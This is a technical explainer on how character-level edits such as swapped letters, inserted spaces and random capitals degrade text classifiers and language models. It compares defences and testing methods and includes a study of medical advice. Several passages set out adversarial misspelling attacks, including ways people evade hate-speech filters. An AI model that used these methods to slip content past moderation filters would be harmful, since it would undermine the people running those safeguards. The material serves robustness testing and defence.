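The recognizer was tested against an attacker rather than random noise. The attacker could swap two neighbouring inner letters, delete an inner letter, add one inside the word, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key. It could not edit words of fewer than four letters or very common function words. For a one-edit attack, it tried every allowed edit in the review until the classifier's answer changed. For a two-edit attack, it kept the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence and then searched for a second. People read 50 reviews that had fooled the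 classifier this way and judged that 48 still had the same sentiment.

The table gives the accuracy of BERT, in percent, on film reviews labelled positive or negative:

| Defence | No attack | One swap | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Noise augmentation | 90.2 | 68.3 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
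| Open-source spelling checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recognizer, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 85.5 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recognizer, second recognizer | 89.3 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

One well-chosen edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the recognizer with the neutral word restored it to 75.0%. When the edits were limited to swaps, that version lost no accuracy, as its design implies.

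The defense lowers accuracy on clean text by two points, and can lower it more where rare words matter. In a paraphrase detection test on 200 sentence pairs, replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89% to 84% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower clean accuracy on these pairs, and accuracy after one edit was still 84.5%, compared with 60% for BERT alone.

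Whether a defence is worth losing two points of accuracy on clean text depends on the threat. Ribeiro and colleagues found that one random character swap changed 5.2% of BERT's predictions on airline tweets, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 5.2 points. If a classifier only has to handle ordinary typos, such a defence could easily do more harm than good.

#### Why fewer outputs help

The most accurate recognizer protected BERT less well than a less accurate one. Across all four kinds of edit, the version with a second recognizer got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version with the neutral word, but fewer attacks on BERT succeeded with the neutral word.

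Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. They take a sentence, make every allowed edit to one word, pass all the edited versions through the recognizer and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

sensitivity = average of (different inputs reaching the classifier / edited versions tried).

An attacker needs only one input that fools the classifier, so each additional distinct input gives them another chance. With BERT as the classifier, the recognizer that left unknown words unchanged had a sensitivity of 30.3%, compared with 11.3% for the one that replaced them with a neutral word. For added letters, the sensitivities were 19.2% and 0.8%. An attacker can add a letter inside "awful" in dozens of ways, but with the neutral word, nearly all of them reach BERT as the same text.

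Sensitivity figures can be compared only within one kind of edit. The neutral-word recognizer has a sensitivity of 17.5% for swaps even though swaps never affect it, because a word with six possible swaps that all give the same output still has a sensitivity of one in six.

The same reasoning explains the surprising result that an older network that read whole words was less sensitive to edits than one that read characters. After a single edit of any kind, the word-based network's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while the character-based network's fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. Most misspellings are the same input to a word-based network, so the attacker had fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

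The recognizer predicts one word for each input word, so it can't rejoin "aw" and "ful" when an inserted space splits "awful". At best, it predicts a separate word for each half.

### Training on noisy text

Noise augmentation adds perturbed copies of the training texts, with their original labels, to the training set. It does not change incoming text. Developers can train a new classifier on the combined set or continue training an existing one.

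In the experiment above, Pruthi and colleagues doubled the training set by adding copies of the original texts, each with one random edit. Adversarial training, their other baseline, adds only edited texts that fool the current classifier, then retrains it, and repeats both steps until accuracy under attack on a held-out set stops improving.

Both methods lengthen training but don't slow prediction. The loss of accuracy on clean text varies. BERT lost 0.1 points with random copies and 0.7 with adversarial training, and RoBERTa lost 2.2 points in the reading-comprehension study described earlier.

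The gains vary much more. Training on randomly edited copies raised BERT's accuracy by 4.2 points under a one-swap attack, but lowered it by 4.8 points under an attack that could use any kind of edit. Pruthi and colleagues report that the retrained models learned the edited training texts well but still failed on misspellings of words that were new in the test set. Gröndahl and colleagues' word-based classifiers, however, recovered most of their loss from random splits. A training set can cover most random splits of common words, but not every edit an attacker might try.

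#### From one edit to another

Training on one edit probably won't help with another. In the toy tokenizer used earlier, a space, a capital and a swap each break "terrible" into a different sequence of pieces. A classifier that learns to link one of these sequences with bad films learns little about the other two.

Bitton and colleagues' results fit this expectation. They tested five hate-speech classifiers, four of them trained on successive rounds of texts that people wrote to fool earlier versions. The fourth-round classifier scored 81.1 on clean text and 58.4 on text with split words. The first-round classifier fell less, from 57.8 to 52.5, but it also started lower. The extra rounds raised the score on clean text by about 23 points but the score on split words by only about six.

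Some evidence suggests that training on one kind of noise can make a model less sensitive to another. After training on character swaps, Heigold and colleagues' tagger handled scrambled words better, but replaced characters slightly worse. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares training on character noise with training on word noise by measuring divergence, which is how much a model's output changes when its input becomes noisy. At a character noise level of 10%, divergence was 0.30 without augmentation and 0.17 after training on either kind of noise.

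That is surprising, because the same paper finds that character edits at this noise level change the token sequence six to ten times as much as word edits do, with five tokenizers. If the 10% refers to characters in one case and words in the other, that difference explains part of the gap, since editing 10% of characters affects far more than 10% of words. Even so, the two kinds of noise give the model very different input. Perhaps training on either one makes the model rely less on any single word, which would help with any edit that destroys one.

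The safest policy is to train on every edit likely to appear in the classifier's input, at realistic rates, except one held back to test whether the benefit carries over to an edit the model wasn't trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' learnability study, accuracy improved most for the edits that a model could most easily learn to detect.

### Separating case from spelling

Changing a word's case can change its tokens. In an example from Powalski and Stanisławek, RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps "acknowledgement" whole but splits "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six pieces. Lowercasing solves this by discarding the capitals, but a model can also keep the capitalization as separate information.

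Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, used inline casing to make their translation model less sensitive to capitals. Their program lowercases the text, splits it into subwords, and adds a token after each subword that had capitals. One token marks a subword in all capitals, and another marks a capital at the start. "TASTY" becomes "tas", the all-capitals token, "ty" and the all-capitals token again. The model gets the same subwords whether or not a Reddit user writes in capitals, and can still learn what the capitals mean. The added tokens make the input longer.

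Inline casing had little or no effect on translation scores, but this result doesn't show whether the method works. The researchers counted only 36 unusually capitalized words in one of the test sets, too few to move the average, and suggested testing on text in full capitals instead.

UniCase gives a clearer answer. It adds no tokens. Each token's embedding is the sum of one for the lowercase form and one for the case pattern (lowercase, capital first, or all capitals), plus the usual one for position. "Awful" and "AWFUL" then share everything except the small case part. With 32,000 lowercase entries, the model covers a vocabulary of about 90,000. During its initial training it predicts the hidden word and its case separately, with the error

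L = L_word + 0.1 × L_case,

so that spelling counts ten times as much as case.

Powalski and Stanisławek trained UniCase and a comparable RoBERTa from scratch on the same web text. These are their averages over the eight GLUE tasks:

| Text | UniCase | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.29 | 82.87 |
| All lowercase | 82.80 | 82.31 |
| All capitals | 83.07 | 77.19 |

Converting text to capitals lowered UniCase's score by 0.22 points and RoBERTa's by 5.68. On film reviews, though, UniCase scored slightly lower than RoBERTa on the original text (92.8 against 94.0) and higher only on the capitalized text (92.8 against 89.1).

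Unlike in the robustness tests described so far, Powalski and Stanisławek put the task's training texts in capitals too. RoBERTa could therefore adapt to capitals during training, but it still lost almost six points. A RoBERTa classifier trained on normal text and tested on capitals would probably lose more.

Neither method has an obvious way to handle random capitals, and plain lowercasing handles them better. Both methods split a word where its case changes, so "MacDonalds" becomes "mac" and "donalds" in Bérard and colleagues' system, and "RoBERTa" becomes "Ro", "BERT" and "a" in UniCase. "AwFul" in mid-sentence would likewise break near the stray capital. The pieces would keep their link to the lowercase spelling, but the split would cause much the same problem as an inserted space.

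### Reading characters or bytes

Byte-level models avoid fragmentation but have many more tokens to process. To keep this manageable, recent designs group the bytes into chunks and do most of the computation on the chunks.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* describes one of these designs, which splits text at whitespace. A small network turns the characters of each word into a single embedding, a large network processes the sequence of words, and another small network generates the next word character by character. The researchers trained versions at three sizes and compared each with a subword model that needed the same computation and was trained on the same text.

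One study compared hierarchical models with subword models on prompts that were either put entirely in capitals or had 10% of the characters in each word permuted, randomized or deleted. The hierarchical models lost less accuracy under every perturbation and at every model size. With full capitals, the subword model's accuracy dropped three times as much as the hierarchical model's.

The two designs did about equally well on clean text. The hierarchical one has more parameters for the same amount of computation (about 9.3 billion against 7.0 billion at the largest size). It also trained more slowly at the middle size, taking 2.3 seconds per step compared with 1.6 for the other design.

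#### Random case and spaced-out capitals

Two other designs went through harsher tests on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations and guessing gives 25%. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) presents H-Net, which learns during training where to put the boundaries. The tests include random case, which capitalizes about half the characters, and "AntSpeak", which capitalizes everything and puts a space between all the characters.

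| Model | Clean | Random case | All capitals | Spaced-out capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 79.1 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, 16 trillion tokens | 80.7 | 65.0 | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| Byte Latent Transformer, 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 80.6 | 65.7 | 77.3 | 57.9 |
| Subword Transformer, 1.3-billion scale | 58.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 | 31.6 |
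| H-Net, 1.3-billion scale | 62.2 | 44.1 | 61.7 | 31.1 |

H-Net handles changes in capitalization much better than the small subword model. Random case reduced the subword model's score almost to the level of guessing, while H-Net kept about half of its lead over guessing. Full capitals lowered H-Net's score by half a point and the subword model's by 15 points.

H-Net is much more sensitive to inserted spaces than to capitals. It scored 61.7% on text in capitals but 31.1% on capitals with spaces (AntSpeak), no better than the subword model, so the spaces must have caused nearly all of the damage. A likely reason is that models like H-Net still depend on spaces to find words. The hierarchical transformer splits at whitespace by rule, and a simpler version of H-Net learned to put most of its boundaries there. AntSpeak is an extreme test, and a single split such as "aw ful" would do much less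 harm.

Training on more data can make a model about as robust to noise as working with bytes instead of tokens. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, nearly matched the Byte Latent Transformer on random case and beat it on capitals separated by spaces. Pagnoni and colleagues report an average of 64.3 for both models across five kinds of noise, but the byte model's five scores average 65.1. This is consistent with their statement that it did better overall, though by less than a point.

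Reading bytes doesn't help much if the model is otherwise weak. Hwang and colleagues also trained a smaller, plain byte-level Transformer without chunks. It scored 41.5% on clean text and 39.0% on text in capitals, compared with 54.5% and 38.9% for the subword model. Its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but it was only about as accurate as the subword model on text in capitals.

#### Work from 2026

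Newer models show the same pattern with capitals. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a byte-level model scored 39.7% on uppercased HellaSwag, against 29.6% for a subword Llama 3.2 at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.0% over clean and noisy versions, against 27.7% for a Transformer, but both figures are too close to guessing to conclude much.

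*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) shows the trade-off in code generation. A byte-level model solved 26.2% of the clean problems and 18.7% of the perturbed ones, while a subword model solved 32.9% and 14.9%. The gap was largest for changes to whitespace and indentation. A third model, trained mostly on compressed text, solved 32.9% and 19.1%, so the loss on clean problems may be avoidable.

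Developers may not have to train a byte-level model from scratch. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, convert an existing subword model by training a byte-level copy to imitate it. Their copies lost two to three points on average on clean benchmarks. The copy may not handle typos any better than the original, so developers who convert a model for robustness should test the copy on noisy text before using it.

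### The remedies against each edit

| Remedy | Space inside a word | Random capitals | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the input | Simple rules repair few split words | Lowercasing removes them completely | A word recognizer removes nearly all the harm from inner swaps |
| Noise augmentation | Large gains for word-based classifiers | Gains likely if the training copies include them | Small gains under attack |
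| Separating case from spelling | No effect | Strong on full capitals, doubtful on stray ones | No effect |
| Reading characters or bytes | No gain for H-Net when every letter is spaced out | Large gains | Smaller losses with 10% of characters permuted |

For a small classifier already in use, the option that takes the least work is probably to lowercase the text and retrain with added copies of the training texts that contain inserted spaces and swapped characters. A word recognizer is worth adding if people are likely to misspell words on purpose. Developers should clean the training texts the same way as incoming text, so that the classifier learns from the kind of input it will receive.

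## How far random edits stand in for real errors and deliberate attacks

The remedies above are useful only if the edits in the test resemble those in the text the classifier will receive. They may not, because people don't make mistakes at random, heavy edits can ruin a text, and attackers choose their edits deliberately.

### People don't misspell at random

Belinkov and Bisk compared artificial and real errors in translation from French, German and Czech into English. They tested three systems trained on clean text. Nematus takes subwords as input, char2char takes characters, and charCNN builds a representation of each word from its characters.

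They used four kinds of artificial noise:

- swapping one pair of neighbouring inner letters in every word of at least four letters ("noise" becomes "nosie")
- shuffling all the inner letters ("nisoe")
- shuffling all the letters ("iones")
- replacing one letter in every word with a neighbouring key ("noide")

The real errors came from records of people's mistakes: Wikipedia's edit history for French, Wikipedia revisions and texts by language learners for German, and essays by non-native speakers for Czech. The researchers listed the known misspellings of each word, then substituted a misspelling for every word in the test texts that had one. This changed 41% of the French words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech.

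The table gives BLEU scores:

| Language and system | Clean | Letters swapped | Neighbouring keys | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
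| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

Real errors did less damage than the artificial ones, but they also affected fewer words than the keyboard rule, which altered every word. The scores therefore don't show which kind of error does more damage per altered word.

More worryingly, systems can rank differently on swapped letters and real errors. On Czech, charCNN did best with swapped letters and worst with real errors, while Nematus did the reverse. A developer who chose a Czech system by its swap score would have lost only about two points on real errors. On German, charCNN came first on both.

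Training on artificial noise did little to help with real errors. After training on swapped letters, the French charCNN scored 42.6 on swapped text, as high as it scored on clean text without that training. On real errors it scored 16.4, a point lower than without the training. No artificial noise, alone or mixed, raised the score on real errors above 18.7. Training on real errors raised it to 36.0 but lowered the score on clean text to 28.8. Some of that gain is probably memorization, because the training and test errors came from the same list.

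To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. In 34% the writer had spelled a word by its sound, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and in 32% a letter was missing. None of the four artificial rules produces either kind of error. The result may therefore apply more to those rules than to random edits in general, since a rule that deletes random letters is easy to write. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 paper by Karpukhin and colleagues with the opposite finding in its title: *Training on synthetic noise improves robustness to natural noise in machine translation*.

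Real misspellings can also do more harm than random edits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald made at most one edit per text. A random swap lowered RoBERTa's score on film reviews from 94.0 to 76.2, and a misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings lowered it to 64.0. Perhaps the list contains few short function words like "the", so the misspelling more often changes a word that matters.

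#### Misspelling on purpose

Deliberate misspellings follow different patterns. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences people had written online. They chose sources with hate speech and sensitive search queries, where writers have reasons to disguise words. Their program grouped words that sound alike and kept those with similar spellings.

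People capitalize part of a word to make a point ("democRATs"), break it up with hyphens ("de-pres-sion") or repeat letters ("diiirty"). Random uppercasing with a 10% chance of changing each letter turns "democrats" into "democRATs" about once in 1,900 tries.

Le and colleagues also generated every misspelling that TextBugger's rules allow for certain offensive words, then looked for them in real comments. For five common insults, at least 50 Reddit users had written 51.6% of the misspellings. For a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of the misspellings appeared in 34 million news comments. The second figure probably understates how realistic the rules are, because even a collection that large will miss many typos people make.

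#### Why random edits are still useful

Examples of realistic errors are scarce. Belinkov and Bisk had misspellings for 65,156 French words but only 1,344 German ones. They also used only errors that replace one word with another, which excludes words split by a stray space.

Random edits can be generated without records of real mistakes. The tester knows which edit caused a failure and how many edits were made, and can run the same test in any writing system that has the feature being edited. Character swaps work in any alphabet, random uppercasing works in Greek and Cyrillic as well as Latin script, and inserted spaces work wherever spaces separate words.

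Testers can match the mix of random edits to the errors found in real messages. If a third of the mistakes in a sample are missing letters, a third of the random edits can delete letters.

### Heavy edits can ruin a text

A changed prediction counts as a failure only if people can still read the text and would give it the same label. Moradi and Samwald checked this with 20 people, who each judged 30 texts containing one to three edits each. On average, they found 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. The texts mixed all the character edits, including swaps and case changes, with three mild word edits such as repeating a word.

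The participants saw the original text beside each edited one, which probably made the edited texts easier to understand. Even so, character edits look much safer than the harsher word edits, such as deleting a word or adding a negation. Only 39% of the texts with these harsher edits stayed meaningful and kept their label.

The models coped less well than the people. These are the scores after at most one swap or one word with its case toggled:

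| Model | Questions: clean | Questions: swap | Questions: case | Reviews: clean | Reviews: swap | Reviews: case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 76.2 | 78.3 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 93.1 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 79.1 |

The task in the first three columns is to classify questions by the type of answer they require. ELMo, which takes characters as input, had the lowest scores on clean texts but scored roughly as high as the others on texts containing an edit.

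These drops seem too large. Averaged over all the character edits, RoBERTa lost 18.4 points on reviews with one edit and 21.9 with up to four. If one random edit made nearly a fifth of the predictions wrong, four should affect many more. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that one swap changed only 3.8% of RoBERTa's predictions on tweets. The comparison between people and models probably holds, but the exact figures need confirmation.

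#### How many edits are too many

Chen and colleagues' numbers are more reliable because their toolkit, RobTest, made at least 100 altered versions of each text at each noise level. Its typo rule deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats characters. It has no separate edits for spaces inside words or random capitals.

They measure the perturbation degree as the number of changed characters divided by the length of the text. Three people also judged 50 texts at each of several degrees, all of which had fooled a model. A text was valid if it was comprehensible, its label still applied, and the part that determined the label kept its meaning. The accuracy figures are for RoBERTa-base on 1,000 short film reviews:

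| Characters changed | Average accuracy | Reviews with every version right | Valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | |
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% | 94% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 6% |

At a 30% edit rate, average accuracy is 30 points below the clean score, but only about a quarter of the misleading texts are valid. If the same share of the misleading random versions is valid, real failures account for only about eight of those 30 points, compared with about ten of the 11 points lost at a 10% edit rate. The heavier test therefore appears far more damaging but reveals no more real failures.

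Spreading the edits out keeps many more texts valid. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one edit per word, all the sampled texts were valid with 30% of the words changed, and 82% were valid with half the words changed.

To combine the degrees into one score, they start with the heaviest and update step by step towards the lightest:

V_t = β × V_(t−1) + (1 − β) × θ_t

Here θ_t is the model's score at step t, V_t is the running result and β is 0.5, so the lightest edits get half the weight. The paper recommends a smaller β to emphasize heavy edits, but in this formula a smaller β gives them less weight.

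Validity is also a problem for adversarial attacks, perhaps a worse one. In a separate check of three published attacks, Chen and colleagues found that only 20.0% to 31.5% of the altered texts were valid. A random test that makes one edit in each of a few words per text avoids most of this problem, especially if someone reads a sample of the results.

### An opponent doesn't choose by chance

Suppose a classifier labels the ten-word film review correctly, and only one of the 28 possible inserted spaces changes its answer. A tester who tries one random space misses that space 96% of the time, but an attacker who tries all 28 always finds it.

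More random draws reduce the uncertainty slowly. If N independent draws all leave the label unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that the share of harmful edits is below about 3/N. After 300 such draws, that share could still be about 1%, so about 33 of the 3,276 ways to put three spaces into different gaps in the review might still flip the label.

One misclassified review is enough to prove that the classifier has a weakness, provided people can still read the edited text. This is true even if the tester found the edit by luck, and an attacker can use the same edit.

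Passing a test can prove that a classifier is robust in two situations. The tester may have tried every allowed edit, which is feasible when inserting one space into a short text. Or the model's design may make failure impossible, as when it lowercases its input and so can't be affected by random capitals. Both guarantees cover only those edits.

#### Many random tries can beat a search

In Chen and colleagues' table, RoBERTa's average accuracy was 90.1% with 5% of the characters changed, but it classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the reviews. If random edits had been equally likely to cause an error in every review, the worst-of-N formula implies that almost no reviews would have been classified correctly in all 100 draws, so some reviews must be much more robust than others.

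Chen and colleagues also ran a search that used the model's confidence scores to target important words. As expected, its edits did more harm on average, leaving the model 71.7% accurate. But the model classified 66.3% of the reviews correctly after every edit the search tried, nearly twice as many as with the random edits. The researchers suggest that the search tried a narrower range of edits because it changed only certain words.

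This is an exception, since a search usually finds more damaging edits than chance does, as Pruthi and colleagues' search did. Still, anyone who can resubmit a text a hundred times doesn't need a sophisticated method to fool the classifier.

#### Edits outside the test

An attacker can also use edits that the tester never considered. Le and colleagues used the spellings they had collected to attack classifiers of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, and compared the results with TextBugger's. They then cleaned the texts by removing accents, replacing look-alike symbols and running a spelling corrector.

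The table shows the share of correctly classified texts that each attack flipped, averaged over the three tasks:

| Attack | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, text cleaned | Uncased BERT | Uncased BERT, text cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 79% | 64% | 83% | 69% |
| Human spellings | 85% | 84% | 75% | 63% |

The spelling corrector barely helped RoBERTa against human spellings. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to capitals, as in "democRATs". Lowercasing might therefore have protected RoBERTa better, but even uncased BERT failed on most of the texts.

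### Advice to patients

Many classifiers face no deliberate attacks, only users who type carelessly. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how such typing affects medical advice from GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's message, and 147 health questions from Reddit.

The models answered in free text, and a small Llama model reduced each answer to three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a lab test. The study is therefore close to a classification test.

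Only one of its nine changes, the whitespace rule, closely resembles an edit covered here. It inserts one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions in the text, inside or between words. The typo rule inserts or replaces letters at 3% of positions but never swaps them. The case rules put the whole text in uppercase or lowercase. The other changes include exclamation marks, altered gender markers and more colourful or uncertain language.

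A language model can give different advice when asked the same thing twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original message. These are the remaining increases, in percentage points, for the decision about managing at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
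| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Doctors' answers were used to judge which changes in the advice were wrong, but they were available for only some of the cases. Extra whitespace and lowercase text often shifted the advice towards staying at home. Typos changed the advice about as often, but the 1.0-point increase towards staying at home was not statistically significant.

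The effect was much smaller for the other decisions. Extra whitespace changed the advice on visiting a clinician by 0.9 points and the advice on further resources by 0.3 points, though the smaller change could be chance. In the paper, the range of 7 to 9 percent describes changes of advice in either direction, but MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported it as an increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine changes.

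Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The study also found about 7% more errors for female than for male patients after the whitespace edits. These results are a good reason to check the direction of the changes and who they affect, as well as how many there are.

A second experiment used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions, in four formats including simulated conversations. Whitespace lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.7 to 9.1 points, typos by 6.5 to 7.5, full capitals by 6.9 to 8.0, swapping the patient's gender by 7.4 to 7.7, and exclamation marks by 5.2 to 7.6. Oddly, these different changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so something common to all the altered runs, other than the edits, may have contributed.

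*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that language models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or style of language changed. That comparison doesn't cover typos or stray spaces, although one of the patient-message researchers told MIT News that some changes disrupt models but not human clinicians.

### What each test can establish

| Test | If the classifier fails | If the classifier passes |
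|---|---|---|
| Random edits | It has a weakness, provided the text is still readable and keeps its label | It usually copes with this edit at this rate |
| Collected human errors | It will probably struggle with similar writers | It usually copes with the errors in the collection |
| Adversarial attack | An opponent with the same access can fool it | This search didn't find a way to fool it |
| Every allowed edit | The tester knows all the harmful edits for these texts | None of these edits can fool it on these texts |

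A company that sorts customer emails can learn most of what it needs to know from random edits and a few hundred real messages. A forum that filters abuse should also attack its own filter and collect the spellings that get through, because some users will keep trying new spellings until one works.
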